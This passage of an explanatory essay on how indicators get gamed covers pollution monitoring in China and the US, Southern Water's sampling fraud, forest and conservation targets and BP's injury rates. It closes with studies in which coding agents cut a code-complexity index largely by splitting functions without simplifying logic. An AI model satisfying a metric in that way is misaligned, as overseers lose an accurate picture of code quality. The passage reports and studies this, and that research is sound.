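The ages of city leaders count against the innocent explanation that companies won more business because running the stations helped them get to know city officials, though Fisman and colleagues can't rule this out entirely. Senior city officials retire at 60 and must be able to serve at least three years in a new post, so those aged 58 or over at the National People's Congress in March 2018 had little hope of promotion. The increase in contracts came from cities whose party secretary, the top local official, would be 57 or younger at the congress, and it dropped off sharply at 58.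 An older party secretary could get to know a company just as easily, but had less to gain from a lower pollution reading.

The contracts may also have affected which polluters were punished. Fisman and colleagues compared plants within 15 kilometers of a station with plants 30 to 45 kilometers away. After a city signed with its assigned company, the quarterly chance of an air-pollution penalty fell by 2.2 percentage points for nearby plants relative to distant ones, a large shift given an average chance of about 3%. Most of this came from a 1.8-point increase for distant plants, and the chance for nearby plants fell by only about 0.4 points. The nearby plants were larger and emitted more, so officials were directing more of their effort at plants that polluted less. Penalties for other kinds of pollution, such as water and noise, showed no similar shift.

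### What the satellites could miss

Fisman and colleagues infer from the gap between station readings and satellite-based estimates that companies altered readings in exchange for contracts. Nobody observed a company doing so. The satellite-based estimates are also imprecise. They come from a model that combines satellite observations with atmospheric simulations, and after adjustment for differences between stations and between days, the coefficient linking them to station readings was only about 0.3. A real fall in pollution of a few percent at the stations might therefore be hard to see in these estimates.

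Averaging over 10 kilometers adds to the problem because the area within 3 kilometers of a station, where Yang and colleagues found real improvement, is only 9% of a circle with a 10-kilometer radius. A city could therefore clean up around its monitors without noticeably changing the average.

Two other findings make a genuine local cleanup less likely. A second satellite dataset with finer spatial detail also showed no significant change after the contracts, and penalties for nearby plants did not increase. Rain normally washes particles out of the air, but the link between rainfall and the stations' readings weakened after a contract. This hints that someone might have been spraying water around the stations on dry days to lower the readings, since spraying would make rain matter less.

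### How much of the improvement was real

China's air did get much cleaner. *China’s air quality policies have swiftly reduced pollution, improved life expectancy*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), reports that particulate pollution fell by 41% between 2013 and 2022. EPIC expects the average person to live about two years longer if the reduction lasts. It calculated this gain with its air-quality index, AQLI, rather than by counting avoided deaths. The index combines satellite-derived pollution levels with an estimate that every additional 10 micrograms per cubic meter of fine particles (PM2.5) shortens life by 0.98 years.

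The satellite-derived data aren't fully independent of the stations, because scientists calibrate them against ground monitors. But the distortions researchers found after automation amount to a few percent, far too little to explain a 41% fall.

The distortion accounts for a larger share of the reported decline over short periods. Fisman and colleagues estimate that contracts with assigned companies explain about 19% of the fall in reported PM2.5 between November 2017 and October 2018. About 13% of cities had such contracts, each contract lowered readings by about 6.1%, and the national decline was only about 4.2%. This estimate is rough because it compares a single November with a single October, and it leaves most of that year's decline unexplained. In their data, the satellite-based estimates of each month's worst pollution were roughly flat from 2016 to 2018 while the station readings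 kept falling.

Reported PM10 rose in 2012 and 2013 while the satellite measure was falling, because automation had led many stations to stop underreporting. Comparing official figures from before and after automation therefore understates the real improvement, while comparisons within the later period are likely to overstate it.

So most of the fall in measured pollution over the decade was real, although no study gives an exact share. The readings were much less reliable for comparing cities over a year or two, which is how the government used them when it ranked cities and promoted their leaders. Pollution also remains high, and AQLI's *China factsheet* (2025) puts particulate levels in 2023 at more than five times the World Health Organization's guideline.

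### What happens when one route closes

Closing one route makes the others more attractive by comparison. Suppose a city must lower its reading by 30 units to reach a target, and lowering it by *x* units costs *x*²/2 by misreporting, *x*² by tampering with samplers and 3*x*² by cutting emissions. These numbers are invented, but the order of the routes is plausible. The city minimizes its total cost by dividing the 30 units so that one more unit would cost the same by any route.

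| Routes available | Misreporting | Tampering | Emission cuts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 18 | 9 | 3 | 270 |
| Tampering and emission cuts | 0 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 675 |
| Emission cuts only | 0 | 0 | 30 | 2,700 |

Ending misreporting more than doubles both tampering and real emissions cuts. The reform is still worthwhile, since emissions fall by 7.5 units instead of 3, but three-quarters of the improvement in the reading is still fake. Preventing tampering as well would make all of the improvement real, at ten times the original cost. Many cities would then miss the target or look for a method the government hadn't thought of, such as cleaning up only around the monitors or hiring the monitors' operator.

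When one route to blue-sky days is closed, officials shift to others because they need a certain number of days and have to make up any they lose. If the city instead earned a fixed reward for each day, and using one route didn't make another harder, closing one wouldn't change how much officials used the others.

Peng Yingdeng, an air-pollution expert whom Caixin interviewed about the mist cannons, thought such violations were unlikely to stop unless the government changed how it assesses officials. Fisman and colleagues suggest the narrower remedy of restricting the business that a city can give to its stations' operator. They note that this might discourage companies from bidding to run the stations.

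So far the government has relied mainly on better technology and tougher penalties. China Daily (2020) said that artificial intelligence, satellites and big data had made falsification "almost impossible". But Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026) reports that the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said fraud by monitoring agencies was still a serious problem. A new environmental code, in force since August 2026, bans interfering with sampling, swapping samples, altering monitoring conditions and fabricating records. Xinhua's list of banned practices does not include giving a station's operator other work.

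## Protecting the stock only when and where it is measured

Every monitor covers only certain days, places or batches, and people take the result as representative of the rest. An optimizer that knows in advance what the sample will cover can protect that part and neglect everything else. The readings no longer represent the whole, but they are accurate and no one has tampered with the instruments, so checks on the records and equipment find nothing wrong. Some Chinese cities did this when they cleaned the air mainly around their monitors.

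Suppose a forestry company manages 1,000 hectares, and inspectors judge it by 50 hectares of marked plots. If the company fells half the trees outside the plots and none inside them, the inspectors find an intact forest, although only 52.5% of the trees are left.

An optimizer can also protect the stock only on the days it is measured. Suppose a town's air averages 20 micrograms of particles per cubic meter, the limit is 15, and the monitor runs every sixth day. If the town cuts pollution by 5 micrograms on those days only, the recorded average meets the limit while the true average falls to about 19.2. If a cut costs the same on any day, the town pays a sixth of the price of real compliance. When a monitor covers a fraction *s* of days and the optimizer improves only those days by *x*, the recorded average improves by *x* and the true average by *sx*. Sparser sampling therefore means that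 a good reading takes less work to produce and reflects less real improvement. This works only if the town knows the dates. Otherwise it would have to cut pollution every day to be sure of passing, and a one-in-six sample would be noisier than a daily one but not biased.

Protecting something only on the days it is measured works if it can change overnight, as emissions can. A lake can't be full of fish on the day of the survey and empty for the rest of the year, so an optimizer that is depleting a slow stock has to protect the measured places instead, as the forestry company does. But people often judge a slow stock by its output, which can change quickly. The equipment at a sewage works wears out over years, but the staff can improve the outflow on the morning it is tested.

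### Cleaner air one day in six

Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for fine particles and other pollutants, and state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether each area complies. An area over the limit is in "nonattainment". Its factories face stricter permits and costly emission controls, and its state can eventually lose federal highway funding.

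Many particle monitors draw air through a filter, which a technician has to collect and a laboratory has to weigh. To save money, the EPA let many of them run only every sixth day, and each year it published the next year's dates. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite observations to examine air quality on the other five days. The study covers 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013.

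Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. It stayed level across the five days when the monitor was off and dropped on the sixth. Few things other than the monitoring schedule follow a six-day cycle, and monitored days fall equally often on every day of the week. Adjusting for weather and season didn't change the estimate.

Zou also looked at places where nobody had a reason to behave differently on the sixth day. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants that mostly followed the same calendar but had no legal limit. The most convincing comparison uses 490 sites where the monitor was retired. Because the calendar was national, Zou could tell which days a retired monitor would have run. The gap at these sites was about 2.1% while the monitors operated and disappeared after they closed.

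It disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been scheduled for monitoring. Pollution on the other days hardly changed, so polluters had been reducing their emissions on monitored days rather than shifting them to unmonitored ones. The schedule left the air slightly cleaner than no monitoring would have, but it also made the air look cleaner than it was.

The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it was largest when it mattered most for compliance. It exceeded 7% when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, which was then 15 micrograms, and it was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. If the gap at ground level matches the 7% gap in the satellite data, a county that recorded exactly 15 micrograms during such a period really averaged about 15.9.

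Individual factories seldom know last month's readings, and one factory can do little to change a county's average, so Zou looked at local governments. They issue public warnings on bad-air days that ask people to drive less and save energy. Among 6,232 warnings from 2004 to 2013, a warning was about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. The difference amounts to roughly 100 warnings in ten years, which is too few to produce the whole gap, but it shows that some governments timed their warnings to the monitoring schedule.

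The evidence about industry is more indirect. Large gaps were more common in counties with a lot of wood-products manufacturing, where plants ran at about 60% of capacity and could move production between days. Zou didn't observe any plant doing so.

Sites that ran every third day had a gap of less than 0.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Doubling the frequency may remove most of the problem, though Zou found a significant response at one-in-three-day sites far from any daily monitor.

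### Switching monitors off when bad air is coming

A monitor that samples every day has no scheduled off days to exploit, but the agency that runs it can switch it off. Federal rules typically require a monitor to take at least 75% of its scheduled samples each quarter, and the EPA generally ignores the missing days. In many states the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts air quality, so it knows which days to miss. Suppose pollution averages 13 micrograms per cubic meter on three-quarters of days and 25 on the rest. The true average is 16, but a monitor that missed exactly the bad days would report 13.

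In September 2013, officials closed two of three lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey as political retribution, causing days of traffic jams. A state monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse recorded nothing for 13 days around the closure, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, and the outage began three days before the lanes closed.

Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined that monitor during 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014. It normally recorded data on 88% of scheduled days. On alert days the rate was about 28 percentage points lower, or roughly six extra missing days out of 21. When they reassigned the alerts to random dates 5,000 times, only 1.4% of the reassignments produced a change in the days around an alert as large as the real one.

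The same test on 1,359 monitors across the country gave a significant result for about 12% of them, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance. Most monitors ran normally through alerts. The suspicious ones clustered in certain areas, such as around Phoenix, where they made up 23 of the 86 monitors tested, and were more common in counties that had violated federal limits. Estimates of pollution on the missing days also showed more very dirty days than these monitors had recorded. The other monitors showed no such difference.

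EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to ready them for a coming pollution episode. That would explain why outages began a few days before an alert, but it explains outages on the alert day itself less well, and it doesn't obviously explain why outages were more common in counties with compliance problems. A monitor that tends to miss the dirtiest days understates pollution, whatever the motive for taking it offline.

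### The inspector general's evaluation

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later examined both scheduled off days and unscheduled gaps. It compared pollution on days when monitors were online and offline at 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020. The pollution estimates for both kinds of day came from a model that combines satellite data, weather and ground observations.

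Fine-particle pollution was about 4% higher when daily sites were offline and about 9% higher when one-in-three-day sites were offline. The result for one-in-six-day sites was inconclusive. Zou found almost the reverse, with a clear gap at one-in-six-day sites and hardly any at one-in-three-day sites.

Zou's design is stronger than the inspector general's national comparison, which didn't adjust for season, weather or differences between sites and didn't exclude wildfires. The model also uses ground observations, so its estimates could behave differently on days with and without a reading. The 4% and 9% figures are therefore better treated as a reason to investigate than as measurements of gaming.

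A second analysis tested each site separately, which avoids confusing a dirty site with a dirty day. It covered 877 sites, some of which changed schedule during the period.

| Schedule | Sites tested | Worse air when offline | Worse air when online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent | 423 | 151 (35.7%) | 17 |
| Daily | 609 | 22 (3.6%) | 24 |

The results from the intermittent sites lean heavily in one direction, as they would if people were responding to the schedule. Those from the daily sites don't, although under a looser statistical test, more of them have worse air offline than online. That fits Mu and colleagues' view that a minority of monitors are suspicious and that switching them off is not a national habit.

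If the calculation accounted for the gap, 31 of the 173 sites with worse air when offline (18%) would switch from indicating attainment to nonattainment. The EPA Office of Inspector General said its results did not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site. It also found no improper use of the codes that agencies enter to explain missing data, but the EPA checks very few of them. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, EPA staff selected about 20 data points for detailed review. The inspector general estimated that the agency would submit about 446,000 data points for fine particles alone over the three years such an audit covers.

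The report recommended that the EPA share the monitoring schedule only with the agencies and laboratories that need it, and regularly screen sites against other pollution data. The EPA agreed to both. It had already decided in December 2024 to stop posting future schedules, and it promised an internal screening tool for fine particles by January 30, 2026. But it said its own analyses did not support the report's findings. According to the inspector general, the EPA did not share those analyses.

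Hiding the calendar may achieve little by itself, because the local agencies still receive it and Zou's evidence about warnings points to local governments. A polluter could also work out future monitoring days from an old calendar for as long as the cycle continued. Comparing sites with satellite data does not require secrecy, and can also detect suspicious outages at daily monitors.

Continuous monitors eliminate the off days. By 2023 only 20% of fine-particle sites ran intermittently, down from 58% in 2014, and continuous monitors now cost less per year than filter-based ones. But they can give polluters a different way to game the measurements. In 2017 Texas gave a company near-real-time readings from an air monitor at five-minute intervals. A national media organization alleged that the company used them to adjust its emissions and reduce what a nearby monitor detected. Oklahoma had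 given one of the company's plants similar access, but withdrew it after receiving the same kind of allegation.

### Upstream and downstream of a river station

A river station detects only the pollution that flows past it, so it misses what a factory just downstream releases. China built its national network in the 1990s mainly for scientific purposes and chose sites by features such as a river's depth and speed. In 2003 the central government set targets for the stations, and it came to use their readings in deciding which local officials to promote.

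He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, compared factories on either side of 161 water-monitoring stations between 2000 and 2007. They measured pollution by chemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen needed to break down the organic matter in water. In polluting industries, factories immediately upstream of a station emitted 52% to 57% less of this pollution than those immediately downstream. The upstream factories were also at least 24% less productive, meaning they produced less from the same labor, equipment and materials.

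The productivity gap was close to zero before 2003 and opened that year. It did not appear in industries that pollute little, and it faded beyond about 5 kilometers upstream, because pollution from farther away has mostly dispersed by the time the water reaches the station. The gap came mainly from cities whose leaders still had a chance of promotion. This pattern is hard to explain unless officials were protecting their readings.

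The upstream factories did clean up. On average, they had one more wastewater treatment system than the downstream ones, used less fresh water and ran for nearly 5% fewer hours. They also paid more in pollution fees even though they polluted less, which suggests that officials applied the rules more strictly to them. An earlier presentation of the research, *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (2018), cites an internal order from December 2017 in which a city government told listed polluters to shut down temporarily until readings at the city's three stations met the national standard.

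The gap was larger at automated stations, whose data were harder to manipulate. From this, He and colleagues infer that officials had been altering readings at the manual ones. As with air pollution, protecting the data better seems to have pushed officials toward real reductions, but only where the stations would detect them.

China's rivers did improve in these years. The average station reading rose by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007, and national industrial emissions of oxygen-demanding waste began to fall after 2003. The fall in emissions is evidence of wider progress, but the station readings probably overstate how much the rivers improved overall, because officials concentrated their efforts on the few kilometers upstream of each station.

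The bias can also grow. He and colleagues found no sign up to 2007 that polluting factories were avoiding the stretches just upstream of stations, probably because large factories are slow and expensive to move, but avoidance was more evident in more recent data. A network that was representative when China built it can become less representative as new polluters settle where it doesn't measure.

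### No wastewater to sample

Southern Water, a water company in southeast England, neglected its stock, the equipment at its 365 wastewater treatment works, while its staff could control the indicator on the day it was measured. Ofwat (2019), the economic regulator of water companies in England and Wales, described the case in its decision to penalize the company.

For 2010 to 2015, Ofwat graded the condition of each company's assets as improving, stable, marginal or deteriorating. One of its indicators for sewage treatment was the percentage of works that broke the limits in their environmental permits. A company whose assets fell below "stable" risked a financial penalty. For the next five years, Southern Water could lose up to £16.8 million a year if too many works failed.

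The company took the samples itself. In 2009 a program called operator self-monitoring had transferred responsibility for sampling from the Environment Agency, which enforces the permits, to the sewerage companies. Sometimes a works has too little wastewater at the sampling point to fill a bottle, for instance at a small site outside peak hours or during maintenance. The program's rules counted such a "no flow event" as a pass, and nobody had to take the sample on another day.

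Under that rule, a works scored better with no flow than with a failing sample. A works that would fail on 3 of its 12 sampling days could record 12 passes if its staff stopped the flow on those three days. A separate sampling program under a European directive required a new sampling date after a no-flow event, so a works that had stopped its flow would still have to pass later or stop the flow again.

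Southern Water's staff made use of the rule. Utility Week's *Breakdown*, a trade-press summary of Ofwat's findings, reports that the company examined 584 no flow events and judged it "highly probable" that staff had created 99 of them artificially. Ofwat found that employees, including senior managers, had taken widespread and deliberate measures to prevent sampling. The company discovered the irregularities in November 2017, while gathering material for an Ofwat investigation that began that June.

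Until then its figures had looked excellent. It reported that the share of works in breach of their permits fell from about 4% in 2013–14 to 1% in 2014–15. The following year it announced 99.3% compliance, the best result in its history. Ofwat found that, meanwhile, late investment and poor maintenance had left critical equipment performing badly at a material number of works, and some had spilled wastewater that had not been fully treated. These problems contributed to the false reporting, since the works in the worst repair were the most likely to fail if sampled.

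Ofwat calculated that Southern Water had avoided £91.2 million in performance penalties, including an adjustment for the delay. The company agreed to return that money to customers as part of about £123 million in rebates, and Ofwat reduced a further penalty from £37.7 million to £3 million because of the settlement. Ofwat left any findings on environmental damage or criminal conduct to the Environment Agency.

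In the settlement, Southern Water also agreed not to pay staff bonuses for meeting personal wastewater compliance objectives if the company as a whole missed its wastewater commitments. The trade outlet Megaproject reports that the company has since completed the work it promised in 2019 and accepted further commitments, and that Ofwat widened its inquiries to every wastewater company in England and Wales.

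## Cheap substitutes that the indicator counts as healthy

A monitor can cover every hectare every day, with honest staff and working instruments, and still miss a decline, because every indicator gives the same reading for many different conditions. A map of tree cover assigns the same value to a hectare of old mixed forest and a hectare of eucalyptus planted in rows. This may do little harm while nobody gains from a healthy reading. Once people do, they have a reason to look for the cheapest condition that produces one, which may be worth far less than what the designer had in mind.

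Suppose a hectare earns its owner $250 a year under crops, $200 under eucalyptus and nothing if native forest grows back. A government that wants more forest pays $100 a year for each hectare of tree cover. Eucalyptus now brings in $300, crops $250 and native forest $100, so the owner plants eucalyptus. The payment moves land out of crops, but it doesn't affect the choice between eucalyptus and native forest because it is the same for both. Even if the government doubled the payment, eucalyptus would still earn $200 more than native forest.

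An inspector would find that the trees are real and correctly counted, and more plots or sharper satellite images would confirm the figure. To get native forest, the government has to change what it pays for. A payment of just over $50 is enough to get some kind of tree cover, but native forest would take more than $250, even if the government paid nothing for eucalyptus.

### Plantations and native forest in Sichuan

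China runs two large forest programs. One has protected native forest since 1998. The other, Grain for Green, has paid farmers since 1999 to retire sloping cropland and plant trees on it to curb soil erosion. According to the state forest inventory, forest cover rose from 12% of the country's land in 1981 to 21.4% in 2013. The inventory counts plantations as forest, as does the FAO definition that most national statistics follow. That definition requires more than half a hectare of land, trees that can grow above 5 meters, and canopy cover of more than 10%.

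Hua, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Tree plantations displacing native forests*, distinguished plantations from native forest in a region of about 15,800 square kilometers in south-central Sichuan. They compared satellite images from 2000 and 2015. Using examples of known land cover from field surveys and high-resolution photographs, they trained a computer program to sort each 30-meter pixel into native forest, single-species plantation, mixed plantation, cropland or other land.

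Tree cover in the region grew by 1,935 square kilometers (32%), while native forest shrank by 138 square kilometers (6.6%). Plantations therefore expanded by more than 2,000 square kilometers, and native forest fell from about a third of all tree cover to about a quarter. Of the lost cropland, 56% became single-species plantation, 36% became mixed plantation, and less than 2% returned to native forest.

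Misclassified pixels can't easily explain the growth of plantations. The loss of native forest is less certain, because it is small and because the program classified the older images using examples of known land cover from 15 years later, in 2015 and 2016. Interviews support it, though. Of 82 households that answered the question, 37 (45%) said they had cleared native forest on their land since 1999, and all 37 had replaced it with plantations. These households had all joined Grain for Green and lived near large plantations, so the percentage does not describe the region as a whole.

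The households' reasons resemble those in the eucalyptus example. Among households that had cleared native forest or scrub, about half named profit and a quarter named government encouragement, which could mean anything from regulations to free seedlings. Households that had left their native forest alone most often said they lacked the labor or money to clear it. Hua and colleagues also asked 142 households whether they would switch to a type of tree cover known to be better for the environment. More than half said they would only if it was at least as profitable, and 3.5% said they would unconditionally.

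The study can't show how much native forest would have disappeared without the programs, because it has no comparison region and officials refused to disclose where the programs had operated. Whether the plantations count as a failure also depends on which stock the program was meant to protect. Planted trees may protect the soil on steep slopes, but they protect the forest's wildlife poorly, since earlier fieldwork in the region by Hua and others found less biodiversity in both kinds of plantation than in native forest.

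### Protected area as a target

Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, governments aimed to protect 17% of the world's land and 10% of its seas by 2020. The same target required protected areas to be effectively managed, well connected and representative of different ecosystems. Barnes, Glew and colleagues, in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy*, argue that the percentages became the real target because they were simple and cheap to measure. They compare this to judging a health service by its number of beds, regardless of whether it has trained staff or whether its patients survive.

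Observed data support part of their case. At least 40% of countries had designated 17% of their land as protected. Yet over about a decade, the network of protected areas had become only slightly more representative, no more than it would have if governments had placed the new areas at random. More than a quarter of the world's land ecoregions, and half of its marine ones, had less than 5% of their area protected. Only 30% of marine protected areas had the capacity for effective management.

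The explanation for the observed shortfalls is mostly prediction. Barnes and colleagues expect an area-based target to steer governments toward large tracts that nobody wants for anything else, to multiply "paper parks" that have legal status but hardly any staff, and to take the pressure off a country once it reaches its percentage. The shortfalls fit those predictions, but they would also fit if governments had always preferred cheap land. Barnes and colleagues cite work by Joppa and Pfaff on a bias in protected areas toward high and remote places, published in 2009, before governments adopted the target, so the target may have rewarded an existing habit without creating it.

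A better measure would be impact, which *The mismeasure of conservation* (Pressey, Visconti and colleagues, 2021) defines as the losses a protected area avoids and the recovery it promotes, compared with what would have happened without it. A country might choose between two sites of 1,000 square kilometers each, a cold plateau that nobody plans to develop and a lowland forest that would lose 300 square kilometers to farming over the next decade. Either site would add 1,000 square kilometers to the country's protected total, but full protection would save 300 square kilometers in the forest and nothing on the plateau. The plateau is also cheaper to protect, so a government that only needs the area will choose it. Pressey and colleagues found that proposals for the targets after 2020 still relied overwhelmingly on measures that reveal little about impact.

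### The Red List Index

Barnes and colleagues point to the convention's separate target on extinctions as a better model. That target's indicators include the Red List Index, which Newton warned could distort both conservation priorities and species assessments. The way the index works shows where each distortion would occur.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) assigns each species a category of extinction risk. *Measuring trends in extinction risk*, by Butchart, Akçakaya and colleagues, gives the usual weights as 0 for Least Concern, 1 for Near Threatened, 2 for Vulnerable, 3 for Endangered, 4 for Critically Endangered and 5 for Extinct. The index is 1 minus one-fifth of the average weight across all species. It equals 1 if every species is Least Concern and 0 if every species is Extinct.

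With 1,000 species, moving any one of them to the next safer category raises the index by 0.0002. A move from Critically Endangered to Endangered therefore counts the same as one from Near Threatened to Least Concern. Under an alternative weighting based on relative extinction risk, the first move counts 900 times as much as the second. Butchart and colleagues explain that most versions use equal steps because the risk-based index responds almost entirely to species entering or leaving the Critically Endangered category. Equal steps are reasonable for summarizing trends, but a government that has to raise the index on a limited budget gains most by spending it on the species that are easiest to move.

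The categories are also broad, so a population can change substantially without changing the index. Fuller Lab's *A good problem to have* points out that a species can qualify for a safer category while its population is still "largely depleted" by the standards of a companion assessment of recovery. A government could bring a species just over the threshold and then stop, because a larger population would bring more ecological benefit without improving the index.

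The index counts only genuine changes in a species' status. If researchers discover a new population, assessors also correct the earlier categories, so the discovery doesn't improve the index by looking like a recovery. But somebody has to judge which changes are genuine, and Newton's argument implies that this judgment would come under pressure. A government that wants credit for progress would prefer a safer category, while Fuller Lab warns against the temptation to keep a recovering species in a riskier one so that its funding continues.

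There is little sign so far that either distortion has occurred on a large scale. The index is now a headline indicator for the convention's current goals, yet it is still falling in every region of the world. This suggests that the figures haven't been inflated on a large scale, although some distortion may have made the decline look less steep. The improvements the index did record seem to have come mostly from conservation work. Butchart and colleagues report 68 genuine moves to a safer category among land vertebrates from 1980 to 2008, and attribute all but four to conservation.

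The pressure has also been weak. Only six countries included a national version of the index in their main reports to the convention for the decade to 2020. Most assessments come from specialist groups and partner institutions rather than the governments under review. Future national reports will have the index already filled in, so more governments will be held accountable for it.

### Injury rates at Texas City

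On March 23, 2005, an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, distinguished personal safety (slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time) from process safety (leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and failed alarms, which can cause explosions).

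The stock here is the condition of the equipment and of the habits that keep it under control. An injury rate is a poor measure of that condition, because nearly all recorded injuries come from everyday accidents. Suppose a refinery has 20 such injuries a year, and years of poor maintenance raise its annual risk of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If a campaign about handrails and safe driving cuts the everyday injuries to 12, the injury record improves by 40% even though an explosion has become ten times as likely. There is a 90% chance that the next decade passes without an explosion to reveal the increased risk.

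BP had emphasized personal safety and greatly improved it. The panel found that the company mistook its falling injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable. Its refineries did not reliably meet BP's own standards for inspecting equipment, maintaining critical alarms and emergency shutdown devices, or investigating near misses. The refining business had no senior leader dedicated to process safety, and BP had not shown that it effectively held executives or refinery managers accountable for it.

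These findings show which kind of safety got attention, but they are weaker evidence than a bonus for low injury rates would be. Injury rates did have consequences outside the company, though. According to CBS News, the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board found that the federal workplace regulator concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and that this drew attention away from rarer catastrophes. A low injury rate therefore made an inspection less likely, whatever condition the pipes were in. The regulator had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

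*Risky Rewards*, a book that discusses the accident, argues that the focus on personal safety was not a conscious choice. It says many managers either didn't know that there were different kinds of safety or assumed that improving one would improve the other. Workers were getting hurt less often, so the company was improving the kind of safety it measured.

The panel's report doesn't prove that trust in injury rates caused the disaster. The panel's charter ruled out assigning blame or looking for the root causes of the accident, and the panel worked in 2006, after BP had begun making changes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which did investigate the causes, blamed organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of BP and called on the company to adopt new indicators of safety.

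### Splitting a function

The condition of a codebase, meaning how easily people can change it without breaking it, is hard to observe directly. One common stand-in is cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of branches in a function plus one. A branch is a point where the code can go one of two ways, such as an "if" or a loop. A function with many branches has many paths to understand and test.

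*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) bases an index of erosion on this measure. Each function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

Take a program with one function of 36 lines and 11 branches. Its complexity is 12 and its mass is 12 × 6 = 72. The program also has ten small functions, each with 9 lines, a complexity of 3 and a mass of 9. Several parts of the program use each small function. The total mass is 162, so erosion is 72/162, or 44%. A programmer can split the large function into three helpers with 4, 4 and 3 branches, plus a short function that calls them in order. Or the programmer can rewrite it, for example by replacing six of the branches with a lookup table.

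| Version of the large function | Branches | Highest complexity | Erosion | Erosion with helpers merged back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 12 | 44% | 44% |
| Split into helpers | 11 | 5 | 0% | 44% |
| Rewritten with a lookup table | 5 | 6 | 0% | 0% |

Both new versions score as healthy, but splitting the function is usually quicker and less likely to break anything. A split makes the code easier to work with if each helper does one job that a reader can name and test, even though every branch is still there. The index is the same if the programmer cuts the function at arbitrary points, although the reader then has to open four functions to follow what used to be in one.

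SlopCodeBench applied the index to coding agents, which are language models that write and run code with little supervision. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages. At each stage the agent receives a longer specification and must extend its earlier code. It never sees the tests or the quality scores, so erosion was measured here but was not a target for the agent.

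Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts across 15 models. Agents tended to add new logic to functions that were already large. One program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. Erosion rose in 53% of 473 human-written repositories, but the two figures are only loosely comparable, because an agent's stage adds a whole set of features to a young program, while a human commit may change a few lines of an old one. Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. It cut average erosion by a third to more than a half, depending on the model, but in most cases the code still got worse from stage to stage.

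### Coding agents with a complexity limit

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) gave agents the measurements while they worked. Each time an agent changed the code, it received a list of the changed functions whose complexity exceeded 6 and a request to bring them under that limit. The message ended with general advice on clean code, including a warning against arbitrary one-line wrappers. A control group received only the advice, so any difference between the groups came from the measurements and the stated limit.

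The effect on the index was large on SlopCodeBench's problems. To find out how much of it came from splitting functions, Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function with only one caller were part of that caller. They also counted branches across the whole program, because splitting a function doesn't remove any.

| Model | Erosion with advice only | Change with complexity reports | Change after merging | Change in total branches |
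|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.43 | −0.42 | −0.04 | −16% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.53 | −0.53 | −0.08 | −16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.70 | −0.69 | −0.06 | −14% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −4% |

Haiku had little erosion left to remove, because the advice alone had already lowered its figure by 0.38. For the other three models, erosion fell almost to zero. Only 8% to 18% of these three models' improvement remained after merging, whether or not the agents also received reports on which changed lines their tests had missed. Most of the fall in the index therefore depended on how the agents divided up the code.

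The other 82% to 92% isn't necessarily fake, because merging undoes useful helpers as well as pointless ones. Chapados and colleagues applied it to both groups to check the result, not to estimate the effect of splitting. In an illustrative review of the 20 largest reductions by DeepSeek and GLM, they judged that 17 had divided the code into named concepts that a programmer could test separately. Total branching also fell by 14% to 21% for the three models, which splitting can't explain.

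The agents also did better on most of the measures they never saw. Redundant and duplicated code declined for the three models, and the benchmark's hidden tests generally ran more of their code. The benchmark's own erosion score fell too, but that is weak support because its formula is nearly the same as that of the measure the agents saw, and splitting code lowers both.

The programs worked about as well as before. With complexity reports alone, the share of hidden tests passed changed by 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. With both kinds of report, it fell by 1.7 points. That drop is just within the margin of error, but a second statistical analysis suggested a small real loss. When agents received only the reports on untested lines, erosion rose for the same three models, perhaps because the agents gave less attention to structure.

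In a second benchmark, Commit0, agents rebuild existing software libraries from their specifications. Erosion fell there too, but by less. Total branching fell by 16% for Luna but changed by less than 4% for DeepSeek and GLM, and the share of the code that the hidden tests reached did not detectably change. The DeepSeek and GLM agents had therefore mostly rearranged the same logic.

The agents in these experiments received only feedback and instructions. Nobody trained them on the index. Such training would reward whatever kind of splitting lowered the index most easily. The warning against wrappers may have restrained the agents further. The experiments also didn't measure the stock itself. Chapados and colleagues propose a benchmark that would. It would give agents a long series of change requests for code written with and without the reports, and record how much effort each change takes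 and how often the changes are correct.

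## How a well-controlled indicator loses information without any cheating

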